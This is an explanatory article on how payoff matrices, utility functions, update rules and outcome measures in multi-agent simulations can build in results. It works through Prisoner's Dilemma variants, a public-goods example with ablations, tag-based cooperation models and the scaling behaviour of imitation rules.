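# Payoff Choices in Multi-Agent Simulations and Results They Build In

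## What are payoffs in a multi-agent simulation, and who sets them?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which many separate decision-makers, called agents, interact repeatedly while a researcher records what happens to the group. The agents may represent people, animals, firms or states, or they may themselves be AI systems. In most simulations of cooperation and conflict, each agent receives payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for that agent. The person who built the simulation usually sets these numbers.

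Social scientists and biologists call the method agent-based simulation. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Introduction to agent-based modeling*, a chapter of their textbook on evolutionary games, define it as modelling in which every individual in the real system, and every interaction between individuals, has its own counterpart in the program. Models built from equations tend to work with averages or a single representative individual. They are easier to analyse, and a solution holds for every case the equations cover. But to keep the mathematics tractable, modellers have to make assumptions, such as an infinite population or agents who know exactly what each strategy would earn on average. A simulation can do without both. It can also make every agent different, or place agents on a map where they meet only their neighbours. However, a complicated program is hard to understand,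 and each run shows only what happens under the values chosen for it.

### A game in four numbers

Much of this work rests on one small game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows what the other will do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made the game famous, put it in dollars. In the version that Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes, a player earns the following:

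| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **You defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all do.

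The ordering T > R > P > S creates the trap. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for cooperation.

Infinitely many sets of four numbers meet these conditions, but occasionally the situation being modeled determines the numbers. *Our very first model* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) describes two people who each have $1,000 and can either keep it or transfer it to the other, with every transfer doubled. If both keep their money, each has $1,000. If both transfer it, each has $2,000. If only one transfers, that person ends with nothing and the other with $3,000. These rules fix all four payoffs, provided the two people care only about money. Axelrod's leading example is two industrial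 nations with trade barriers against each other's exports, but nothing in that example determines that the temptation payoff is 5 and the payoff for mutual free trade is 3.

### Three families of agent

Payoffs have no effect until agents respond to them. The update rule is the procedure agents use to change their behaviour in response to payoffs, and the common families of agents differ mainly in their update rules.

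In evolutionary models each agent carries a strategy, and strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. In the biological version, which works by selection, an animal inherits its strategy and keeps it for life, and its payoff is Darwinian fitness, its expected contribution to later generations. In the social version agents copy others who are doing better, and payoffs usually stand for preferences. *Introduction to evolutionary game theory* (2024), another chapter of the same textbook, explains that the mathematics can be the same for both, because a modeller can always treat a change of strategy as one agent dying and another being born.

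Agents trained by reinforcement learning work from their own experience of trial and error. Researchers call the payoff signal from which such an agent learns its reward (a wider use of the word than the R in the table). Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, see this as a remedy for a weakness of imitation models, which is that people generally observe what others do and not what they earn. The method that recurs in this literature is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, an estimate of the total reward to expect from taking that action there. After each round it corrects the entry it has just used:

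Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far new experience overwrites old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest table entry and occasionally tries one at random. The modeller's payoffs enter the update as r, so the table reflects their size as well as their order.

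In simulations that use language models, the newest family, the modeller states the payoffs in a prompt. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against simple programmed opponents. Every round, the prompt listed the four outcomes with Axelrod's numbers, gave up to ten recent rounds of history, put the chance of a further round at 70%, and told the model to think about which action "best serves your long-run interest". Nobody wrote a rule for when to cooperate. Builders of earlier simulations had to code every social tendency by hand, as Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, whereas a language model generates its behaviour from text. The modeller can more or less do without an update rule,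 but someone still has to choose the payoffs.

Some simulations combine these families. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports evolutionary tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed against classic hand-written strategies.

### Four places where the modeller's values enter

Izquierdo and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma in a textbook model small enough to show everything a modeller decides. A population of 100 agents starts with a random mix of cooperators and defectors. At each step, every agent picks another at random, plays the game once and records its payoff. Each agent then has a 10% chance of revising its strategy. To revise, an agent looks at one other agent, chosen at random, and copies its strategy if that other agent earned more. In nearly all runs, every agent soon defects.

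The game's payoffs are the most visible choice, and the user types them into a box. The example uses T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which are the payoffs from the money-doubling story in thousands of dollars. Axelrod's numbers would produce exactly the same runs, since this update rule depends only on whether one payoff is larger than another. Many other rules also depend on the sizes of the payoffs, so changing the numbers can change the outcome even when their order stays the same.

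The utility function is less visible. It is the rule that turns an agent's situation into a single number, which the agent acts to raise. In the textbook model, an agent's utility is its own payoff. Suppose the modeller had kept the same four payoffs and the same imitation rule, but let each agent value the average of its own payoff and its partner's. Two cooperators would then score 2 each, two defectors 1 each, and a mixed pair 1.5 each. A cooperator would always score at least 1.5 and a defector at most 1.5, so cooperators would never have a reason to switch, while defectors often would. Starting from even one cooperator, the population would end in full cooperation.

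Averaging payoffs may suit agents that represent members of a family, but it would be odd for agents that represent rival firms. In reinforcement learning, choosing the reward involves the same decision. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) separates cooperative settings, where all agents share one reward or pursue the average, from mixed-motive settings, where each agent has its own reward and social dilemmas can arise. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) used as a baseline Q-learners that each pursue their own payoff, and found that they defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tirapongprasert and colleagues give their language model a utility function as a phrase in English, and how much the opponent's welfare belongs to one's "long-run interest" is left to the model's interpretation.

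Changing only the update rule can reverse a result. *Introduction to evolutionary game theory* shows this with a different game, in which two agents earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they fail to match. If 80% of a large population starts with A, an A-player earns 0.8 on average and a B-player 0.4, so agents who copy better-earning strategies move towards A until B disappears. Under a second rule, a revising agent tries each action once, against a new random opponent each time, and keeps whichever earned more, choosing at random after a tie. From the same starting population, the trial of B succeeds 20% of the time, and B then wins whatever A earned. Both trials fail 16% of the time, and the agent chooses B in half of those cases. So 28% of revising agents choose B, more than the 20% already playing it, and the share keeps rising until everyone plays B.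 Both rules favour actions that earn more, and neither is obviously a less realistic model of how people behave.

The settings of learning agents also affect the results. In one model that Zheng and colleagues review, two Q-learners with fixed payoffs cooperate at a high rate when they retain past experience (a low learning rate, α) and give weight to future rewards (a high discount factor, γ). With other values of α and γ, they defect throughout.

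The outcome measure is the quantity a study reports, and it need not be part of the agents' payoffs. The textbook model plots how many agents play each strategy, but it could have reported average earnings or the gap between rich and poor. Sometimes the choice of measure determines who wins. For his first tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Axelrod asked experts to submit programs, which played 200 rounds against each opponent, and he ranked them by total points. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) used the scores from that tournament to count how many opponents each program had beaten. Tit-for-tat, which had ranked first of 15 with an average of 504 points a game, came last with no wins, because a program that defects only in response to a defection can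 never finish ahead of its opponent. Across the field, the two rankings were essentially unrelated. One can defend total points as the better criterion for a game in which both sides can gain, but Axelrod still had to choose it, and Rapoport and colleagues suspect from the program descriptions that most entrants had been trying to win individual encounters.

Payoffs can also affect the outcome measure itself. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report how often their model picks the optimal action, and against tit-for-tat they count cooperation as optimal. The prompt gives a 70% chance of each further round, so cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points, while alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − 0.49), or about 9.8. If T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, were 5.2 instead of 5, alternating would earn more than cooperating, and the measure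 would have to count some of the same cooperative moves as mistakes.

In a research paper, all four decisions may appear within a page of each other. The agents in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) stand on a square grid and play their four neighbours with T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0. Their reward combines payoff and reputation, and the modeller sets the weight between them. They update by Q-learning, and the reported cooperation level is averaged over the last 5,000 of 100,000 steps.

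### Convention and convenience

Axelrod's four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, are now the usual ones. Rapoport and colleagues know of no justification he gave for them, and they found only one later tournament of the same format that used a different matrix. Studies of newer kinds of agent use the same payoffs. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) gives them to its learners, Ye and colleagues give them to language models, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) states that its payoffs match the classical tournament. Using the same payoffs makes results easier to compare. But if a finding depends on those particular numbers, agreement among studies that all use them will not reveal the dependence.

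Other modellers want a matrix with a single parameter, so that they can plot cooperation against it. The biologist Martin Nowak fixed R at 1 and both S and P at 0, and varied only the temptation b. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma because P equals S, so an agent loses nothing by cooperating against a defector. Zheng and colleagues give as the "standard form" R = 1, S = −b, T = 1 + b and P = 0. That keeps the strict ordering for any positive b, but it makes the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R) equal to the loss from being exploited (P − S). In Axelrod's matrix these are 2 and 1, so no value of b turns Zheng's form into Axelrod's, even after multiplying every payoff by the same number or adding the same amount to each.

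Modellers also tend to adopt a utility function by default. *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics models based on experimental economics data* (2016) is unusually frank about this. It simply uses the values in the payoff matrix as utility, as earlier work had done, and says that how to normalise them needs more study.

Payoffs can sometimes be measured. *Derivation of evolutionary payoffs from observable behavior* (2008) draws on payoffs recorded as average eggs per female for fights between male bowl and doily spiders. A trade dispute has no such unit, and payoffs that stand for preferences cannot be observed directly. Game theorists may not need measured payoffs, because a matrix is meant to capture only the strategic structure that different situations share. The same coordination game with options A and B can represent choosing a side of the road, a messaging app or a restaurant.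 For that purpose, the order of the outcomes may be all that matters, and any numbers in the right order will do. Problems arise when a modeller picks numbers for their order and then uses them in an update rule that also depends on their size, such as Q-learning, or imitation in which the chance of copying grows with the difference in payoff.

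## When is a result built in by the payoffs?

A simulation can produce only what its rules and starting values imply. In that sense every simulated result is built in, but payoffs can still deserve special suspicion. *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer 2014), an essay on how economists misuse their models, describes a theoretical model as an argument that certain results follow from certain assumptions. A simulation is the same sort of argument, with a computer doing the deduction. The deduction can be informative because people are bad at seeing what a set of assumptions implies. For example, nobody could have worked out the ranking of Axelrod's first tournament by looking at his payoff table.

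A headline result is built in when it comes from the payoff choice and not from the mechanism the study credits. Suppose a paper concludes that gossip makes agents cooperate, but the agents would have cooperated under its payoffs even without gossip. The program contains no error, and cooperation does follow from the assumptions taken together, but the conclusion about gossip is wrong.

Two comparisons help show whether the payoffs build in a result. The first removes the mechanism and keeps the payoffs. If the result remains, the mechanism wasn't needed. The second keeps the mechanism but uses an alternative specification, a different payoff rule that represents the same situation equally well. If the result disappears, it depended on a choice that the situation did not require.

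### Four cases

In the simplest case, the agents are rewarded directly for the behaviour that the study reports. Such reward terms are common in reinforcement learning. If a modeller gives agents a point for every act of sharing and they then share, the modeller has learned only that the agents respond to points. That may be enough for an engineer who just wants robots to share, but it is a mistake to report that sharing emerged from the agents' interaction.

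Sometimes the reward and the outcome measure are the same quantity. If every agent's reward is the group's total income, and the main result is that total income rose, this shows that the learning algorithm works. That can be an achievement with many agents, but it is not evidence that self-interested agents would make their group richer.

A result may also hold only in a small region of the possible payoffs. In the repeated game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave their language model, steady cooperation stops being the best reply to tit-for-tat once T passes 5.1, although the usual conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma allow any T between 3 and 6. Someone who drew a general conclusion from T = 5 alone would miss this. Whether a small region is a problem depends on what is known about the real payoffs. A biologist who has measured the payoffs by counting eggs may know that they lie well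 inside the region, in which case its size doesn't matter.

A built-in result is hardest to notice when the payoffs produce it but the study attributes it to another mechanism. The program does include that mechanism, which may operate exactly as the paper describes, but it has no effect on the result.

### A pot, a bonus and a reputation system

Suppose, for example, that four players each have 1 point and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, so each point in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. A player who contributes therefore ends up with 0.6 less than if they had kept the point, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 0.6 more than if nobody had, which makes the game a social dilemma.

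Now the modeller adds a bonus and a reputation system. Players receive a bonus of 0.7 for contributing, which a paper might describe as the satisfaction of doing one's part. After each round, the program publishes how often each player has contributed so far, and players can take these records into account. The table gives each player's gain or loss in a single round.

| Others who contribute | Keep the point | Contribute, no bonus | Contribute, with bonus |
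|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Nobody contributed before the modeller made these two additions, but everyone does with both in place. The modeller could easily report this as a finding that reputation sustains cooperation.

Ablation, which means removing one component of a model and running it again, can test that claim. With two components there are four versions to run. For players who look only at the current round, the table above already determines what happens in each:

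| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **No reputation system** | Nobody contributes | Everybody contributes |
| **Reputation system** | Nobody contributes | Everybody contributes |

The bonus alone explains the cooperation. A player's choice affects her record only in later rounds, which these players ignore. She may be able to estimate from the other players' records how many of them are likely to contribute, but this doesn't change her best choice, because contributing lowers her payoff by 0.6 in every row without the bonus and raises it by 0.1 in every row with it.

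The modeller has to be able to switch off the bonus and the reputation system separately. If the code awards the bonus inside the reputation system, as a "reputation reward", switching off reputation also removes the bonus. Contributions then fall from 100% to zero, and the ablation wrongly appears to confirm that reputation sustained them.

Reputation can sustain cooperation without any bonus if players care enough about the future. Let γ be their discount factor, as before, and suppose that everyone contributes as long as all records are clean and stops for good after the first lapse. A player who always contributes gets 0.6 a round, worth 0.6/(1 − γ) in total. One who keeps her point gets 1.2 once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is therefore at least as good if γ is 0.5 or more. For such players, the bonus and reputation are each enough reason to contribute in the full model. A modeller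 who removed the bonus, put it back and then removed the reputation system might see no change either time and wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She would have to remove both to discover the mistake.

Full contribution can also result from the bonus and reputation combined. With a bonus of 0.3, always contributing earns 0.9 a round, and the threshold for γ falls to 0.25. If γ is 0.4, the bonus alone is too small to give contributing the higher payoff, and reputation alone can't sustain full contribution, but the two together can.

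The same game shows what goes wrong when a study reports the reward itself as its outcome. If the multiplier is reduced to 0.9, the pot destroys value. If the bonus is also raised to 0.8, a contributor gets back 0.225 of her point and loses 0.775, which is slightly less than the bonus, so everybody contributes. The average reward is then 0.7 a round, compared with zero if they all kept their points. Excluding the bonus, however, each player loses 0.1 a round.

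### Picking assumptions to get a result

Pfleiderer, who teaches finance at Stanford, argues that a reasonably skilled theorist can produce a very wide range of results by choosing the right assumptions. He compares this to an empirical researcher keeping only the data that support a conclusion. The theorist works backwards, asking which assumptions would make some arrangement optimal in the model. Pfleiderer doesn't accuse theorists of dishonesty, and he notes that the selection need not be deliberate. He also sees nothing wrong with working backwards as such, since it can be useful to know what a conclusion requires. But if a model can be found for almost any result, finding one for a particular result is very little evidence about the world.

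His main example depends on something close to a payoff choice. In 2012 the economists Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz circulated a paper arguing that banks do best with high leverage, which means financing themselves mostly with debt such as deposits. In their main model a bank's assets carry no risk, and the objective rises linearly with the share of assets financed by deposits, so the best share is 100%. DeAngelo and Stulz acknowledged that they had left out taxes, deposit insurance and other important influences on real banks. *The Economist* nevertheless reported in 2013 that they had shown banks are better off highly leveraged.

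Pfleiderer calls a model a chameleon when people use it to draw conclusions about the real world but defend it as a mere theoretical exercise when someone questions its assumptions. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, reproduces the passage that explains how this happens. An author, Q, derives a result X from certain assumptions. Other people then write "Q shows that X" as shorthand for a statement that includes the assumptions, and some readers begin to take X as a plausible claim about the world. Payoffs are easily lost in this way because they often take up only one line of a methods section, and a summary of the paper is more likely to mention the reputation system than the payoff of 0.7.

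Pfleiderer proposes filtering models by comparing their assumptions with what people already know about the world before applying them. This works well for some payoff choices. One can ask whether anybody actually receives a bonus for contributing, and whether it plausibly outweighs the cost. The filter works less well for a temptation payoff of 5 in a trade dispute, because there is no known quantity to compare it with. Commenting on Pfleiderer's essay, Paul Krugman said one should ask of an assumption, "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" (quoted in himaginary, 2014, *カメレオン*, a Japanese blog post). Axelrod's numbers are realistic enough to explain what a social dilemma is, but not necessarily to predict how often people in one will cooperate.

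### Agreement between models

When nobody can check an assumption directly, a modeller can still change it and see whether the result still holds. The population biologist Richard Levins proposed a general version of this strategy in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He suggested treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. If the models all lead to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem.

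His example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third with one gene that has two variants. The first two ignore genetics, so the result can't depend on how any one of the three treats genetics.

Levins also gave an example of a result that fails the test, namely that a high natural growth rate leads to a smaller average population. According to Levins, one can derive this from the standard equation for population growth,

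dx/dt = r · x · (K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. He traced the result to a double role of r. A high r makes a small population grow faster towards K, as intended, but it also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had meant r to represent. Adding a term −px for deaths from predators can reverse the result. With a constant K the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Payoff parameters can have double roles too. In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma that Zheng and colleagues call standard, b sets both the gain from exploiting a cooperator and the loss from being exploited, so an effect of "temptation" in that game could equally be an effect of fear.

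In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Levins was offering a way to confirm claims without observations, and that it would work only in unusual circumstances. If scientists know that at least one model in the set is true, then whatever all the models predict must be true. But they seldom know that, and Levins himself called the models lies. Several false models may agree because they share a false assumption. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, complained that his critics had turned an account of how scientists build models into a classification of finished ones. He still held that an inference becomes more reliable when several models jointly support it.

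The philosopher Michael Weisberg offered a more careful defence in 2006. He argued that scientists can compare models to identify the structure they share and the result that goes with it. They can then claim that if a real system has this structure, and nothing else interferes, it will show this result. Weisberg argued that this conditional claim can have some support without a direct test, because scientists have other grounds for trusting the mathematics they use to describe the structure. They still need observations to establish whether a particular system has the structure.

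Orzack and Sober's worry about shared assumptions applies to payoffs. In the pot game with the reputation system and the 0.7 bonus, everybody contributes every time as the multiplier varies from 1.3 to 3.9. They still contribute if they are placed on a network or meet new partners every round, as long as each group has four members. A paper could report all this as evidence that the effect of reputation is robust, even though every run included the bonus.

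Robustness is more useful for working out which assumptions a result needs. *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* explains that if a result holds across a family of models, only the assumptions those models share could be necessary for it. The runs of the pot game therefore show that no particular multiplier is necessary. The bonus and the reputation system were both present in every run, so either could be necessary, and finding out which requires a run without one of them.

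### When the missing action does the work

Modellers also choose which actions their agents can take, and this choice can build in a result even when the payoffs do not. In the best-studied example, *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) reported that cooperation between strangers can arise when agents donate to others who resemble them in some arbitrary trait, called a tag. The agents need no memory of past encounters.

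The population has 100 agents, each with a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent meets three others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Donating lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Each agent then compares its score with that of another agent chosen at random, and the higher scorer's tag and tolerance pass to the next generation, with occasional mutations. Over 30,000 generations, agents donated in 73.6% of encounters, even though selection seems to favour agents that receive and never give.

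This result would pass a reasonable test of its payoffs. *Replication, Replication and Replication* (Edmonds and Hales, 2003) reprints the original figures for different costs of donating. The donation rate stays between 73% and 74% as the cost rises from 0.05 to 0.3, then falls to 60.1% at 0.4, 24.7% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6. Cooperation almost disappears at high costs, as one would expect, but the headline result doesn't depend on setting the cost at exactly 0.1.

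The result depends on a detail of the donation rule. An agent donates when the difference between its tag and the recipient's is no larger than its tolerance. Tolerance cannot fall below zero, so even an agent with zero tolerance donates to anyone with exactly the same tag. Successful agents pass on exact copies of their tags, so groups with identical tags soon form, and their members cannot refuse to donate to one another.

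The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt tested this in 2002 by letting tolerance fall as low as minus one millionth, so that an agent could refuse to help even an agent exactly like itself. The donation rate dropped to about 1.5%. Riolo and his colleagues disputed the conclusion but accepted that cooperation emerged in their model only under some conditions.

Edmonds and Hales then rebuilt the model from its published description and tried several variations of their own. With three meetings per generation and a cost of 0.1, they obtained the following:

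| Change to the model | Donation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7% |
| Agents donate only if the difference is strictly less than their tolerance | 0.0% |
| Copying adds a little noise to the tag | 1.5% to 5.1% |
| All tolerances fixed at zero, ties between scores broken at random | 75.3% |

A little noise destroys exact copies but leaves tags very similar, so it should have made hardly any difference if similarity were sustaining cooperation. Edmonds and Hales also counted donations between agents whose tags were not identical and found almost none. They restated the finding more narrowly: compulsory donation to agents with identical tags can establish cooperation where groups can copy their tags exactly.

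The update rule also affected the results. At two meetings per generation, Edmonds and Hales's first version gave a donation rate of 42.6%, against 4.3% in the original. They traced the gap to how ties were handled. In the variant that matched the published figures, an agent whose score equalled its rival's kept its own traits. Under that rule, fixing all tolerances at zero gave no donations, probably because agents that start with different tags never donate, so they always tie and never copy one another. Tolerance may therefore have helped to start cooperation in the original model, though it did little to sustain it.

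One could describe a forbidden action as an action with a prohibitively high cost, and in that sense the tag model contains a hidden payoff. But varying the cost and benefit of donating, the model's only explicit payoffs, would not reveal it.

A conclusion can be true even if the simulation that made it famous did not support it. Later models do show tags supporting cooperation among agents that are free to cheat. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007), both cooperators and defectors can carry any tag. Cooperators help anyone with the same tag, at a cost c to themselves and a benefit b to the recipient, while defectors never help. Cooperators prosper under one tag until defectors with the same tag appear and exploit them. Cooperation then collapses, and later a few cooperators establish themselves under a new tag.

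To find out who does better on average, Traulsen and Nowak add up two kinds of contest. Between cooperators and defectors with the same tag, a cooperator earns b − c against its own type and −c against the other, while a defector earns b against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. If the tags differ, two cooperators still earn b − c from each other and every other pairing yields 0. With K tags, and mutations equally likely between all types, contests across tags arise K − 1 times as often as contests within one. The combined payoffs come to K(b − c) − c for cooperators and b for defectors, so cooperators are more common if

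b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1)

The benefit has to be more than three times the cost with two tags, but only greater than the cost with very many tags. These thresholds hold for rare mutations and weak selection.

The important assumption here is that a single mutation can turn a defector into a cooperator with a new tag. If separate genes control tag and behaviour, that change requires two mutations at once, and for small mutation rates the necessary ratio of benefit to cost becomes very large. Traulsen and Nowak conclude that tags would then have to be combined with population structure, meaning limits on who meets whom.

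Lee Spector and Jon Klein had found such an effect in 2006. They placed the agents of the 2001 model on a ring, where each could meet only its two immediate neighbours, and kept Roberts and Sherratt's rule that agents may refuse. The donation rate recovered to 55.8%, and to 84.1% with a lower mutation rate. But *Evil green beards (2014)* points out that agents in structured populations can also use tags to withhold cooperation. Traulsen and Nowak note that structure can sustain cooperation without any tags, so crediting tags for the result on the ring requires the same four runs as the pot game, with and without tags, both on and off the ring.

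## Which changes to the payoffs change the outcome?

In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, one can calculate the effect of a payoff change without a simulation. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so on average it earns Rx + S(1 − x). A defector earns Tx + P(1 − x).

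The usual update rule for such a population is the replicator equation, under which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With only two strategies it reduces to

x′ = x(1 − x)[(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)]

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The square bracket is the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors'. Change stops if one strategy has disappeared (x is 0 or 1) or if the bracket is zero. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for x gives the mixed equilibrium:

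x* = (P − S)/(R − T − S + P)

The bracket changes linearly from S − P, when cooperators are very rare, to R − T, when nearly everyone cooperates. It therefore crosses zero in between only if those two differences have opposite signs. Otherwise there is no mixed equilibrium, and one strategy always does better.

### Three games from one matrix

Changing a single number in Axelrod's matrix is enough to produce a different game:

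| Game | T, R, P, S | Bracket | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | −1 − x | No cooperators |
| Snowdrift game | 5, 3, 1, **2** | 1 − 3x | One third cooperators |
| Stag hunt | **2**, 3, 1, 0 | 2x − 1 | All cooperators if they start above one half, none if they start below |

With the original payoffs the bracket is negative for every x. Even a population that starts with 99% cooperators loses them all.

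Raising S from 0 to 2 makes cooperating the better reply to a defector, while defecting remains the better reply to a cooperator. The population settles at one third cooperators from any mixed starting point, because cooperators increase below that share and decrease above it. Both strategies then earn about 2.33, which is less than the 3 that everyone would earn if all cooperated. Biologists also know this game as hawk–dove.

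Cutting T from 5 to 2 instead makes copying the other player's move the best reply. This game is called the stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together. When exactly half the population cooperates, cooperating and defecting earn the same, but any departure from one half grows.

Many smaller changes have no effect on where the population ends up. Raising S from 0 to 0.9 slows the cooperators' decline, but they still die out. Once S passes 1, the value of P, they survive, and their share is (S − 1)/(S + 1), which is 20% when S is 1.5. Cooperators also die out if T falls from 5 to only 3.1. At 2.9 they can win, but only if they start above 91% of the population. With both S and T at 2, cooperators always earn more and take over, a case called the harmony game. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, counts twelve possible orderings of the four payoffs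 when R is larger than P. In a well-mixed population, they lead to only these four outcomes.

Modellers can change which game they are simulating without meaning to. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) represents an institution's reward for a strategy by adding a fixed amount to every payoff that strategy earns. Giving cooperators this bonus in Axelrod's matrix would raise R and S by the same amount. A bonus below 1 would not change the final outcome. A bonus of 1.5 would turn the game into a snowdrift game with half the population cooperating, and any bonus above 2 would make everyone cooperate.

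The same thing happens in larger groups. In the pot game described earlier, every contribution returned 0.4 to each of the four players, however many others contributed. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) studies games in which each further contribution is worth more or less than the one before. Suppose each is worth 1.4 times the previous one. The first still returns only 0.4 to its contributor, but the fourth returns about 1.10, more than the one point put in. A player now gains by contributing if everyone else does, and the pot game has become a coordination game like the stag hunt. In a well-mixed population, contributors take over if they start as more than 89% of the population.

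Other changes cancel out. Adding 3 to both P and S leaves the replicator equation unchanged, because only their difference enters it. But P is then 4, so mutual defection has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation and there is no longer a social dilemma. A study that reported only the cooperation rate would show the same result for both games. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, R − P also cancels out of the replicator equations, because they fix T − R and P − S at 1. They describe the dilemma as weaker when R − P is larger, but this difference can affect which strategies survive only in their other simulations, where agents are placed on a grid.

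### Rescaling the payoffs

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number k multiplies the bracket by k. The population moves k times as fast but towards the same equilibrium, since k cancels from the formula for x*. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs changes nothing. In both cases, the players' preferences and the game's equilibria stay the same.

Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, shifts and rescales the payoffs so that R is 1 and P is 0 wherever a strategy's success depends on payoff differences. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in Axelrod's matrix and then halving the results gives T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. Any game in which R is larger than P can then be plotted as a point with S on one axis and T on the other. Prisoner's dilemmas are the points where T is above 1 and S is below 0.

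However, this works only if the update rule also ignores the scale of the payoffs. The Fermi rule, which is popular in simulations and borrows its formula from physics, does not. An agent i picks another agent j at random and copies j's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(πj − πi)/K))

where πi and πj are the two agents' payoffs and K is the amount of noise. Suppose K is 1 and j has earned 2 more than i. Then i copies j with probability 0.88. If the modeller divides all payoffs by 10, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the probability falls to 0.55, little better than tossing a coin. Mistakes become more common too, as the chance of copying someone who earned less rises from 0.12 to 0.45. The formula contains only the ratio of the payoff gap to K, so dividing the payoffs by 10 has exactly the same effect as multiplying the noise by 10. A noise level of 1 means nothing unless one also knows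 the payoffs.

In a very large, well-mixed population the Fermi rule still leads to the same equilibria, because agents copy the better strategy more often than the worse one at any scale. In a small population chance matters more. Imagine 99 cooperators and one defector, and suppose that defectors always earn d more than cooperators. If agents revise one at a time by the Fermi rule, the defector's strategy takes over the whole population with probability

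(1 − exp(−d/K))/(1 − exp(−100d/K))

With K = 1, the probability that the defector's strategy takes over is 0.86 when d is 2 and 0.18 when d is 0.2. Otherwise it dies out. A modeller who started many runs this way would therefore see defection win most of them at the larger scale and cooperation win most of them at the smaller one, although the game is the same.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, sort the common imitation rules by what they are sensitive to:

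| Update rule | Multiplying all payoffs | Adding to all payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best-scoring neighbour | No effect | No effect |
| Proportional imitation: copy a better-scoring neighbour with a probability proportional to the gap | No effect | No effect |
| Moran rule: choose among neighbours and oneself in proportion to payoff | No effect | Changes results |
| Fermi rule | Changes results | No effect |

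Copying the best scorer depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't affect proportional imitation as Roca and colleagues define it, because they divide the payoff gap by the largest gap the game allows, which grows by the same factor. If a modeller divided by a fixed number instead, scaling up the payoffs would make agents switch more often. Under the Moran rule, an agent choosing between scores of 3 and 1 picks the higher with probability 0.75. Adding 10 to both scores lowers that probability to 0.54.

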